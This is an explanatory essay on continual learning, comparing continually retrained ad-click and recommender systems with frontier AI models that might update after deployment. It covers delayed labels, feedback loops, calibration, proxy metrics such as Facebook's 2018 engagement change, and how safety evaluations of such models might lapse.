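# What Continually Updated Industrial Systems Predict for Frontier AI Models That Learn After Deployment

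## What it means for a model to keep learning after deployment

In continual learning, a model changes lastingly in response to the data it encounters in use. Companies that rank advertisements, recommend videos or filter spam have relied on it for well over a decade, retraining their models on live data. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, have mostly trained their models and then stopped changing them before selling access. Several developers now want models that keep improving from use, and the older systems provide the closest evidence of how that might go.

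When a model learns, a very large set of numbers changes. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, from early 2026, describes a neural network as a mesh of simple units in which every connection has a weight, a number that controls how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start out random. Training runs examples through the network an enormous number of times, each time measuring the error and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Deployment begins when the model is released to users. After that, the weights still determine every output, but they don't change unless someone has built a system to update them. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment.

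### The update loop

Systems that keep learning repeat a loop of serving, logging, labeling, training, testing and releasing. For example, a food-delivery app's model might use the restaurant, distance, hour and weather to estimate that an order will take 32 minutes. The app logs those inputs, the estimate and the checkpoint that produced it. When the courier taps "delivered" after 41 minutes, the app records 41 minutes as the label, which is the outcome the model should have predicted.

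Overnight, a training program processes the day's records. The estimate for this delivery was nine minutes too short, so the program adjusts the weights slightly towards longer estimates for wet Fridays. After processing all the records, it saves a new checkpoint. Engineers test this checkpoint against the old one on deliveries that neither has trained on. If the new one does better, they release it in stages, perhaps sending it one order in a hundred at first (the canary stage) and the rest if the measurements stay good. If the measurements turn bad, they restore the earlier checkpoint, which is called a rollback.

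The log in this example holds only orders that customers placed. Suppose the model overestimates one restaurant's delivery time by half an hour. Customers see the long wait and order elsewhere, so the restaurant makes no deliveries through the app and produces no labels to correct the estimate, however often the model is retrained. This is a feedback loop, in which the model's outputs shape the data its next version trains on.

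The timing of labels and updates also varies. AI Engineer's *continual learning*, a web explainer, points out that continual learning can proceed in periodic batches as well as one example at a time, and that a label may arrive well after its input. The label for a delivery arrives within the hour, while a fraudulent payment may look like an ordinary one until the cardholder reads a statement.

### Four arrangements

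Language models are usually frozen before deployment and replaced in discrete releases. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Months later, a successor goes through the same steps. Users' conversations may be used to train the successor, but they do not change the model that is answering them. Transformer notes that telling a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on its weights.

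A frozen model can also have written memory. The model saves notes to files, and software returns those notes to its context in later sessions, so its behaviour changes from week to week while its weights stay the same. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes Claude learning from experience in this way. Between sessions, Claude rereads its logs and corrects and reorganises its notes, a process the company calls dreaming. Thomas explains in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* that the memory is saved context for the agent to reread, and that dreaming does not retrain the model's parameters.

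Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which such a memory failed and was then repaired. Claude was playing *Pokémon Red* and had to cross a cave system from west to east. It used a building near the western entrance as a landmark, but its notes placed the building on the eastern side, so each time it left the building it acted as though the cave lay behind it. It fell from the same one-way ledge three times, walked back to the previous town and never reached the city beyond the cave. The researchers then ran the dreaming process on the same folder of notes. The model compared its notes with the verbatim log of the session, found the error and corrected it. With the corrected note, it went straight into the cave and reached the city in just under 2,000 steps.

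That repair was easy because the fault was in one readable sentence. A fault in a model's weights can't be located that way. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that an operator can delete a harmful document from a store that the model consults, but removing a harmful pattern from weights would mean altering the parameters precisely, and "we don't know how to do this reliably". Restoring an earlier checkpoint removes the pattern, but it also removes everything useful that the model has learned since then.

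Some models are retrained frequently, but each new checkpoint must pass tests before it reaches users. The delivery app and the coding agent from the company Cursor both work this way. Cursor updates its agent from user behaviour every few hours. The time needed for testing limits how often such models can be updated.

Without a release gate, a model's weights change during use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights update whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. By month six, CodeBot has different weights from the version that evaluators examined before launch, so the Initiative argues that safety evaluations of such a model expire.

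### Why developers want it, and what stands in the way

A model that kept learning after deployment would be more useful to its users. A coding assistant whose training ended in January has no information about a software library released in March, and it will repeat the same mistake in a team's code even after a hundred corrections. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes deployed systems that accumulate logs and documents but are often no better on day 500 than on day one. Much of a human worker's value comes from learning on the job, and Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, is among those who see the lack of this ability in AI as a major bottleneck to general intelligence. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI disagrees, and expects that developers who keep scaling up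 present systems will get something indistinguishable from human learning anyway.

The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns something new abruptly loses what it knew. This happens because the same weights serve many skills. Training on new data changes the weights to reduce error on that data, and unless old examples are mixed in, nothing keeps the weights near the values that the old skills needed. Researchers first observed the effect in toy networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer cites some evidence that it is worse in larger language models. A model's trained refusals of dangerous requests depend on the same weights as its other skills, so it can lose those refusals too.

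Mixing old examples with new ones helps limit forgetting, but it requires keeping the old examples. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) describes maintenance models at Bosch that had to cover 25 product configurations introduced over five years. The machines produced so much sensor data that storing it all and retraining repeatedly was often infeasible. Methods designed for continual learning lowered cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives, which included ordinary fine-tuning and separate models for each configuration. Forgetting is therefore manageable, at least where the task is narrow and predictions can eventually be checked against machine data.

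For language models the evidence is more mixed. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight update methods on one small open model, Qwen3-8B, and measures forgetting as backward transfer:

$$B = \frac{(a_{n,1}-a_{1,1})+(a_{n,2}-a_{2,2})+\dots+(a_{n,n-1}-a_{n-1,n-1})}{n-1}$$

Here B is the backward transfer, the model learns n tasks in order, and a with subscripts i and j is its accuracy on task j after stage i. For each task before the last, the formula subtracts the model's accuracy just after learning that task from its final accuracy on it, then averages the differences. A negative value means forgetting. For example, if a model drops from 80% to 60% on the first of three tasks and from 70% to 66% on the second, its backward transfer is −12 points.

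In one experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, then to answer biology questions, with 500 training examples for each. A method called GEPA, which rewrites the model's standing instructions and leaves its weights alone, improved performance on the financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain was gone after the biology stage. A model can therefore forget even when its weights are frozen, because new instructions can displace old ones. Only SDFT finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. It changes the weights, but uses the previous checkpoint as a teacher to pull the new one towards its earlier behaviour. Methods that preserve earlier behaviour in this way struggled to replace outdated facts. Online reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights according to a reward for each answer the model produces,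 was better at that but sensitive to noise in the reward.

The three-task experiment was small and used an eight-billion-parameter model, and written memory has done better elsewhere. IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明* reports Anthropic's own figures for database questions in CL-Bench, a continual-learning benchmark, where Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without. The two results are probably compatible, because notes about a database stay useful as long as the questions concern that database, whereas the three-task experiment kept switching to unrelated skills. *When Memories Get Good* predicts that better notes will make this kind of learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027, without a theoretical breakthrough.

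### Frontier models in December 2026

Developers still release frontier models as numbered versions. OpenAI's *Recent news* lists GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 18 November, two months after GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The most direct statement about weight updates is from January 2026, when the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that continual learning at scale "hasn't arrived for frontier models". The autumn announcements are consistent with that statement, but a laboratory could have started since. Developers disclose little about how often they alter a deployed model, and they could change one without changing its version number.

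Retraining on usage data is already for sale outside the frontier laboratories. Inc. Russia describes one seller, Trajectory, an 18-person startup that has raised $45 million. Its customers take an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and connect Trajectory's platform to their own applications. The platform collects data on how well the model performs and retrains it automatically. Trajectory names Rogo, Decagon and the legal-software company Harvey among its clients. All of these details come from the company, and a client list does not show how often any client's model changes or who approves the change. Claims of weekly improvement by xAI, the maker of the Grok models, need the same caution.

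As far as published work shows, changing a model's weights during use is still a research subject. Google's Titans design attaches a small memory module to a frozen core model, and the module updates its own weights whenever the input is surprising. Nested Learning, also from Google, combines fast layers that change immediately with slow layers that stay stable. The model built on it, HOPE, has at most 1.3 billion parameters, compared with an estimated trillion for Gemini 3 Pro. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that such methods are "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". S&P Global describes NVIDIA research on a model that updates its weights while it reads a long text. Such an update counts as continual learning only if it persists after the model finishes the text. In-place TTT, a related method in the eight-way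 comparison, resets the weights after every input.

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. By November, the method Anthropic was publishing was note-taking, which may satisfy many users but does not change the model's weights.

### When a lesson transfers

An ad model and a general AI agent differ in so many ways that a similarity between them proves little by itself. A lesson transfers if the mechanism behind it is present in the new system. The delivery app's bad estimate survived because the model's outputs determined which outcomes the log contained. That lesson applies to a coding agent that learns only from sessions its users complete, because users who give up leave no completed session behind. The engineers' confidence in their overnight test does not transfer, because the test relies on a clock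 to determine the right answer, and a request to tidy up a program has no equivalent measure of correctness. The method also cannot reveal problems unique to general agents.

Five features go a long way towards settling which mechanisms a system has.

| Feature | Delivery-time model | General coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| How clear and fast the label is | A clock supplies it within the hour | A user accepts the code today; a bug may surface months later |
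| How wide the range of outputs is | One number, in minutes | Any text or program |
| Whether the system acts | It only informs a customer | It edits files and runs commands |
| How far one update reaches | Delivery estimates | Potentially every skill, for every user |
| Whether anyone can undo the harm | Usually, with a rollback and a refund | A rollback does not bring back deleted files |

A bad update is easy to spot when a system only estimates times, because a chart of the average estimate will show it jump from 35 minutes to 50 overnight. No single chart can reveal a bad update to a system that can write anything. Late labels also matter more once the system takes actions. If an agent damages a customer's records on Monday and the complaint arrives on Friday, every update in between has trained on logs that record Monday's work as a success.

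Developers have some control over how many users an update affects. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds a small set of trainable weights to a frozen base model, and Google already lets business customers tune its Gemini models this way. If each customer has a separate adapter, anything bad the model learns from one customer's data affects only that customer. LoRA suits small adjustments, but Transformer reports that it cannot handle larger changes to a model's skills.

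## Ad click models trained on a live stream of clicks

Advertising is about the easiest setting in which a deployed model can keep learning. The model outputs one number, the probability that a particular person will click a particular ad, and that person soon supplies the label by clicking or not clicking. Huyen (2022), in *Machine Learning Systems Design*, calls such outcomes natural labels, because the system can score its predictions automatically. A large company collects billions of them. Problems that occur in this setting will probably occur in harder ones too.

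### From a search to a weight update

*Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes the model Google uses to predict clicks on the ads beside its search results. When someone searches, Google gathers the ads whose keywords match the query. An auction then determines which ads appear, in what order and at what price. Advertisers pay only for clicks, so the auction needs an estimate of each ad's click probability as well as its bid. Suppose a hotel bids $2 a click and 3% of people would click its ad, while a hostel bids $1 and 5% would click. Showing the hotel's ad earns Google six cents on average, and showing the hostel's earns five. If the model overestimates the hostel's click rate at 7%, a simple auction picks the hostel, and Google earns a cent less on average each time.

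The model was a logistic regression. It adds up one weight for each feature of the example, such as a word in the query or the user's country, and converts the sum into a probability. It had billions of weights, but a single example involves only hundreds of them. Once the log shows whether the user clicked, the training program adjusts the weights. In its basic form the rule is:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta_i\,(p-y)\,x_i$$

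Here w is the weight of feature i, p is the predicted probability, y is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, x is the feature's value (zero if the feature is absent), and η is the step size. If the model predicted 5% and the user clicked, p − y is −0.95, so the weights of the features present go up. If the user didn't click, p − y is 0.05, so those weights go down slightly. The weights of absent features don't change. Google's version of the rule, FTRL-Proximal, also sets many weights to exactly zero, which keeps the copies of the model in its data centres small.

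Each feature has its own step size, which shrinks as evidence about that feature accumulates. The weight for a common word quickly becomes reliable and then changes little, while the weight for a rare word still changes a lot when the word appears. McMahan and colleagues measured the benefit with AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one. Separate step sizes reduced the gap between the model's AUC and a perfect score of 1 by 11.2%, and they considered even a 1% reduction large.

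Later systems use neural networks and have more components. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou et al., 2022) describes the system that ByteDance built for recommendations and ads. One queue records the features that the model used for each request, and another records what users did. A program called a joiner matches the two sets of records by a key. It keeps older records on disk because a purchase can come days after the ad. Training machines read the matched examples and update their copy of the weights, while separate machines hold the copy that serves users.

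These models take up several terabytes, so copying all the weights to the serving machines every minute would overload the network. Most of the weights are embeddings, lists of numbers that each belong to one user, item or other category. Only a small fraction of the embeddings change in any minute, and Monolith copies only those. If 100,000 embeddings change, the transfer is about 400 megabytes. The weights shared by all predictions change more slowly, and Monolith copies them once a day, when traffic is lowest. The serving model is therefore always a mixture of new embeddings and older shared weights, with no noticeable loss of quality.

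### How much fresh data is worth

*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) gives an early measurement of how much fresher training data improves click prediction. Facebook then had over 750 million daily users and more than a million advertisers. Retraining daily instead of weekly reduced prediction error by about 1%. Combining decision trees with logistic regression improved on either method alone by more than 3%, so model design mattered more at Facebook than the age of the data.

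Liu and colleagues at ByteDance tested much shorter intervals. They took a week of public ad data from the advertising company Criteo, trained a model on the first five days, and replayed the last two days in slices. One version kept training as the slices arrived and copied its new weights to the serving model at a fixed interval, while the other stopped training after day five.

| Interval between copies | AUC, still training (%) | AUC, stopped (%) |
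|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 |
| 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 |

Copying every five hours brought about two thirds of the gain from copying every half hour. Copying every half hour instead of every hour added 0.02 points, not much more than the reported margins of error. A developer who spent a few hours testing each update would have kept most of the benefit on this dataset.

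ByteDance's live results favour frequent updates more strongly. On one of its ad models, continued training improved AUC by 14% to 18% over batch training on each of seven days. These percentages are far larger than the offline gain, and Liu and colleagues barely explain how they calculated them, so they deserve less weight. Still, ByteDance relied on them when it shortened the interval between embedding updates to about a minute.

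ByteDance saves a checkpoint of its training machines once a day. Its engineers had expected to need much more frequent checkpoints, and were surprised that losing a little recent data hardly hurt the model's quality. Liu and colleagues consider a model spread over 1,000 machines, each with a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day. One machine then fails about every ten days, and the updates it received since the last checkpoint are lost. With 15 million daily users, the model loses up to a day of learning for about 15,000 of them, or 0.1%.

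Newer systems still learn from clicks quickly, but with different models and update methods. The four-terabyte ad model in *LFM4Ads* (2025), built for the Chinese app Weixin, updates its weights whenever a user's reaction arrives. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) describes a tiered design in which the serving machines make small low-rank updates within the hour, similar to LoRA adapters. Every hour they fetch a full set of weights from the training cluster to keep the local changes from accumulating into drift. Full retraining can follow after days or weeks, for instance when engineers change the architecture.

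The video company Kuaishou now trains generative models in this way. *TAGR* (2026) describes Kuaishou's live-stream advertising system, which serves more than 400 million daily users. The model generates identifiers of ads to show and trains continually on small batches from the streaming logs. Part of its training relies on a reward model, a second network that estimates how much engagement and revenue a candidate ad would bring. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) explains that a reward model helps because the logs cover only ads that users saw, and trying out other ads on live users can noticeably hurt performance. The reward model learns from real reactions and then scores candidates that nobody has seen.

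This makes training an ad system more like training a language model, because the generator now learns partly from another model's estimates. If the reward model overrates a type of ad, the generator will propose more of it. When users see those ads and don't click, the next round of training on real reactions can correct the estimate. TAGR's engineers run this preference training only intermittently, to keep it stable while the live streams change.

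### Training before the purchase arrives

A model that trains on ad views within minutes often does so before the label, whether the viewer buys, is known. Suppose 2% of the people who see an ad buy the product, but only 40% of purchases happen within an hour. Of 1,000 people, 20 will buy, but only eight will have done so after an hour. A model that counts everyone else as a non-buyer at that point learns a purchase rate of 0.8%. If the advertiser pays $50 per purchase, showing the ad is worth $1 on average, but the system values it at 40 cents and shows less valuable ads instead.

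Waiting for late clicks would correct the labels but delay updates to the model. In *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, Ktena, Myana and colleagues (2019) studied this problem at Twitter, where internal results indicated that even a five-minute delay in updating the model could be very damaging. Twitter therefore added every example to the training data immediately, labeled as a negative. If the user clicked later, Twitter added the same example again as a positive. The earlier negative, which Ktena and colleagues call a fake negative, stayed in the data.

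One can correct for the fake negatives exactly, provided that every positive eventually arrives. Let p be the true rate. Each person contributes one negative record, and a fraction p of them contribute a positive record as well, so the rate b in the training data is

$$b=\frac{p}{1+p}$$

Solving for p gives the correction:

$$p=\frac{b}{1-b}$$

In the example, 1,000 people produce 1,000 negatives and eventually 20 positives. The click rate in the training data is then 20/1,020, or 1.96%, and the formula corrects this to the true rate of 2%. The model learns b, and the serving software converts each prediction to p. The correction matters more when the event is common. If half of all viewers click, the uncorrected model learns a rate of one third.

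The formula removes the duplicates, but it can't account for purchases that haven't happened yet. This hardly matters on an established campaign, because purchases from earlier viewers keep arriving while new viewers enter the log, and the stream contains about 20 positives for every 1,000 negatives. A campaign that started an hour ago has no earlier viewers, so its data contain eight positives and 1,000 negatives, and the corrected rate is still 0.8%. Ktena and colleagues acknowledge that updates from fake negatives always come before those from the positives, and they suggest time-dependent weights as future work.

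They compared several remedies by relative cross entropy, the percentage by which a model's predictions improve on always predicting the average click rate. A neural network trained on 668 million Twitter examples scored 7.81 without correction and 13.58 with the formula above. An older method, which trains a second model to estimate how long clicks take to arrive, scored 12.11 and required the company to store repeated snapshots of the data.

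In live tests, each method then ran on 1% of Twitter's traffic, and the training process produced a new checkpoint every ten minutes. Over a week, the formula raised revenue per thousand ad requests by 54% and the click rate on paid ads by 23%, compared with no correction. A related method that gives each example a corrective weight during training did about equally well. The test ignored advertisers' budgets, so Twitter could not have expected its total ad revenue to rise by the full 54%. The models also learned mostly from ads that the existing production model had selected, so the test does not show how they would behave once they selected most of the ads they learned from.

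One method failed in the live test after scoring 13.57 offline, almost as good as the best. It used a positive-unlabeled loss, which responds to each late click by also reversing the step that the fake negative had caused. In the live test it raised revenue by 37%, but its training became unstable and diverged within two days. It might well have passed a one-day trial. Testing a checkpoint shows how good the weights are at that moment, but an update method can fail later, so engineers have to keep measuring for as long as it runs.

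### Catching a bad update

Google's main test was progressive validation, in which the model scores each new example before training on it and the system records the error. This takes almost no extra computation, because training needs that prediction anyway. McMahan and colleagues found it a good proxy for accuracy on live queries, because in both cases the model scores examples it hasn't yet trained on. Every example is used for both testing and training, so the test has enough data to detect very small changes.

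The raw error is still easy to misread because its best achievable value depends on how often people click, which varies by country and time of day. Google therefore measured the percentage difference in error between each model and a baseline on the same data. It also broke the results down by country, query topic and page layout, because a small overall gain can hide a loss in one country.

Calibration is a separate requirement. A model is well calibrated if, among all the ads to which it assigns a 4% chance, about 4% get a click. The auction depends on this, since a model that doubled every estimate would rank ads by click rate just as well as before but would give the auction the wrong values. Google added a correction layer:

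$$\tau(p)=\gamma p^{\kappa}$$

Here p is the model's estimate, τ is the corrected estimate, and γ and κ are numbers fitted to past predictions and clicks. If ads with a predicted rate of 4% got clicks 3% of the time, and the same ratio held at other rates, γ would be 0.75 and κ would be 1. A more flexible curve that never reverses the order of two predictions significantly reduced bias at the high and low ends. McMahan and colleagues add that they cannot give a theoretical guarantee of calibration's effect because of the feedback loop.

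Progressive validation and calibration are reliable only if the log is correct. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* considers what happens if click records stop arriving while records of displayed ads continue. The joined data then contain almost no clicks, so the model's estimates of click probability fall towards zero, the auction values ads at almost nothing, and fewer of them run. Progressive validation could even show an improvement, since predictions near zero match a log without clicks. As a safeguard, Facebook proposes software that automatically disconnects the trainer from the stream if the distribution of the training data changes abruptly. The model then continues to run with its current weights.

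Google checks these systems at several points. *Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021) recommends testing each saved model on labelled data and watching the input features for anomalies. *SRE for ML* (Underwood, 2021), a talk about keeping such systems reliable, places a quality check between training and serving. It lists events that call for a response, including incomplete data, an unusual distribution in one slice of the data, stuck training and a significant change in model quality. Engineers can measure all of these without knowing why a particular user clicked.

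### What caused the outages

*How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) examines outages in one of the largest and oldest continuously trained pipelines at Google, drawing on almost 15 years of experience with such systems. It classifies each outage by whether it was a machine-learning failure and whether it happened because the pipeline was distributed across many machines. Most of the outages were not centred on machine learning and had more to do with the pipeline being distributed.

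McGlohon attributes 30% of outages to causes inherent to machine learning and 40% to causes inherent to distributed systems. About 70% of outages therefore had no cause specific to machine learning, and some of those also fell outside the distributed systems category. The sample was 96 post-mortems, the reports engineers write after an outage, according to *Notes on machine learning in product*, a set of personal notes. Typical causes were incorrectly validated releases, overloaded servers, and unexpected interactions between systems.

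The 30% may understate the trouble that comes from learning itself, because a post-mortem is written only if someone notices the problem. Underwood (2021), in *ML Outage Fable*, warns that model quality is hard to monitor and that many incidents first come to light in public. Stopped training sets off an alarm, but a model that gets slightly worse each week may never lead to a post-mortem. The shares also count every outage equally, regardless of how much damage it did.

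### What a general agent lacks

Some of this engineering applies to a general agent with little change. An agent that trains on its users' sessions also needs a pipeline spread over many machines, and that pipeline can lose records or join them incorrectly. An automatic cut-off would also work for such an agent. If the share of sessions marked successful jumps from 70% to 95% overnight, software can stop the training before anyone has found the cause.

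Clicks were a good training signal because they were close to what the company wanted. When presenting their paper, McMahan and colleagues noted that a search engine earns money only if the user clicks, so its interests largely match the user's. The match isn't perfect, since a misleading ad can attract clicks and a company can raise revenue by showing more ads, so Ktena and colleagues tracked the click rate alongside revenue. An agent has no equally direct signal for most of its work. For example, a user may accept a report because it reads well and never discover that a figure in it is wrong.

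The correction for late labels works only if the labels eventually arrive. Developers could apply the same method to an agent by recording each session as a success, then adding a second record marked as a failure if a user complains. But most users who find a fault won't report it, and a bug that surfaces in June may be impossible to trace to a session in March. If only a tenth of failures lead to complaints, the formula will give a tenth of the true failure rate. Calibration has the same weakness, because developers could check an agent's predicted probability of success on each task only if they knew which tasks had succeeded.

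Ad models also keep most of what they learn in separate embeddings. A wrong embedding for one user affects mainly the ads that this user sees, and the next day's clicks will probably correct it. That is partly why ByteDance could lose a day of updates on one machine without much harm. A general language model lacks this separation, unless its developer gives each customer a separate adapter. A badly chosen ad also does less harm than an agent that deletes a company's files, because the ad wastes only a little money and attention.

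## Recommender systems that train on what they chose to show

A recommender system chooses which videos, posts or products to show each person from a catalogue too large to browse. Like an ad model, it predicts how people will react and then trains on their reactions. But people spend much longer with a feed than with the ads beside a search, so the system has more opportunity to change what they like. Defining a good feed is also harder than counting clicks on an ad.

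### How a worse video stays on top

Suppose a video app has two candidates for its top slot. In one day it shows video A 900 times and gets 90 clicks, and shows video B 100 times and gets 15 clicks. People click A 10% of the time and B 15% of the time, so B is the better choice. But A has six times as many clicks, and a model that has learned to favour high click counts will rank it first. If the app then gives A 950 of the next 1,000 displays, A gains about 95 clicks and B seven or eight. A's lead in clicks has more than doubled, although people still click it 10% of the time.

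Dividing clicks by displays solves that example, but it fails when the system shows an item mainly to people who are likely to enjoy it. Suppose half of 1,000 visitors are football fans, who click a football video 20% of the time, while the others click it 2% of the time. The app shows the video to 90% of the fans and 10% of the others. It gets 90 clicks from 450 fans and one click from the 50 others, which is a click rate of 18.2%. If everyone saw the video, the rate would be 11%. An editor who relied on the 18.2% figure when putting the video on everyone's front page would expect far too many clicks.

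Real feeds show signs of the same loop. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* examined tweets from early 2023 and found that Twitter's algorithm reduced the visibility of tweets without likes by about 88%. But the audit measured likes weeks after the tweets were posted. A tweet that hardly anyone sees is unlikely to get likes, so we can't tell from this figure how far the lack of likes caused the low visibility rather than resulted from it.

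### Correcting for the system's own choices

The simplest remedy is to choose at random for a small share of visitors. If the app tosses a coin for 2,000 displays, each video is shown about 1,000 times, and B gets roughly 150 clicks to the other video's 100. The drawback is that half of those visitors get the worse video.

Inverse-propensity weighting gets a similar result from ordinary logs, as long as the system's choices involved some chance. The propensity is the probability that the system would show a particular item to a particular person. Each click then counts in inverse proportion to it:

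$$\hat{R}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{c_i}{p_i}$$

Here R̂ is the estimated click rate if every visitor had seen the item, N is the number of visitors, and the sum covers the visitors who did see it. For each of them, c is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, and p is the propensity. In the football example, the fans' 90 clicks count as 1/0.9 each, which makes 100, and the other group's single click counts as 10. The sum is 110, and dividing it by the 1,000 visitors gives the correct rate of 11%.

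The method works because someone with a 10% chance of seeing the video enters the sum only a tenth of the time, and counting that person ten times makes up for it on average. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) uses the same proof to show that, for a model that predicts users' ratings, weighting the errors on the ratings users gave produces an unbiased estimate of the error over all possible ratings.

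*Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the field, warns that the guarantee disappears if the propensities are wrong, and lists checking them in complex settings as an open problem. A company that runs its own recommender has an easier task than an outside researcher, because its software can log the propensity when it makes the choice. *Unbiased Learning for the Causal Effect of Recommendation* (2020) assumes such a log.

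Every option also needs a realistic chance of appearing. If the app shows a video to one visitor in 1,000, a single click counts as 1,000 clicks, and the estimate varies widely from day to day. If the app never shows the video, the log contains no data on it to weight.

An open-ended agent can't meet that requirement. A company with a catalogue of two million videos can guarantee each new video a few displays, but an agent fixing a bug could write any of a practically unlimited number of programs. Its developer does know the propensities, since a language model can calculate the probability of the text it produced. But if each word of a 200-word answer had a 50% chance of appearing, the probability of the whole answer is about one in 10⁶⁰. The log will almost never contain the same long answer twice, and it has no information about most of the other answers the agent could have given.

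Random trials are also riskier when the system can delete files. The correction is still useful when an agent chooses among a few options, such as whether to ask the user before continuing or which of three search tools to call. Developers could safely randomise those choices and record the probabilities.

### Facebook's points for comments

Even with a perfectly corrected log, the model learns to produce whatever the company measures. For most feeds, that is engagement, meaning clicks, comments, shares and time spent. Engagement is a proxy metric, a measurable signal that a company optimises in place of what it wants. Ratings from chat users are also a proxy metric.

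The best-documented case is Facebook's 2018 change to its News Feed, which Hagey and Horwitz reconstructed from internal documents in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021). Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would encourage interaction with friends and family, which he expected to be better for people than passively watching videos. The company called its new metric "meaningful social interactions".

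The measure gave a like one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text five, and a significant comment or reshare 30. Multipliers then adjusted these points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The measure did not distinguish friendly comments from hostile ones, so a long angry comment could earn as many points as 30 likes.

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive material was now doing best. One BuzzFeed list about white people had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all those comments had counted as significant, they would have earned 480,000 points before multipliers. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care had trouble reaching an audience.

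Facebook's own researchers similarly found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage, and that false and violent material was unusually common among reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had moved its posts from half negative to 80% negative. When Facebook surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt their feeds had become worse.

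The change had succeeded by the company's main measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that time on the platform had fallen, as Facebook had predicted, but the decline in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. Engineers looking only at engagement figures would have had no reason to reverse the update.

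Facebook's data scientists later traced part of the problem to one component, which promoted posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. In spring 2020, Facebook reduced the component's influence on civic and health posts, which helped limit false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed extending the change to other subjects. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the extension if it noticeably reduced meaningful social interactions, the same metric the change was meant to repair.

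Facebook disputed the larger conclusion. Its spokesman Andy Stone said a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that a dedicated team worked to limit this. In 2021 the company began expanding tests that, for political posts, gave less weight to predicted comments and shares.

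Stone's point is fair, and the documents support a narrower claim, that people who post for a living changed their posts to suit the ranking. The evidence for that claim relies heavily on what publishers and political parties told Facebook, and they had reasons to blame the company. For example, BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018. In Spain, insults and threats on public pages about politics and social issues rose by 43% over 15 months, but those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence.

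Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what is available for anyone to read. If this is right, the feedback loop extends beyond the app, and a recommender that keeps training learns from posts that people wrote to rank well under its earlier versions.

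### What Twitter's users said they wanted

The Twitter audit in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* is a more controlled test of engagement as a proxy. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American users in February 2023 and preregistered their hypotheses and analysis. At the time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting several kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for two minutes.

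Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in the algorithm's timeline and hid them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. This chronological timeline controls for whom people follow, since someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, judging the author's emotions and their own, and saying whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

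The table gives the average difference between the algorithm's timeline and the chronological one. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings varied within the chronological timeline.

| Outcome | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
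| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such political tweets | −0.18 |

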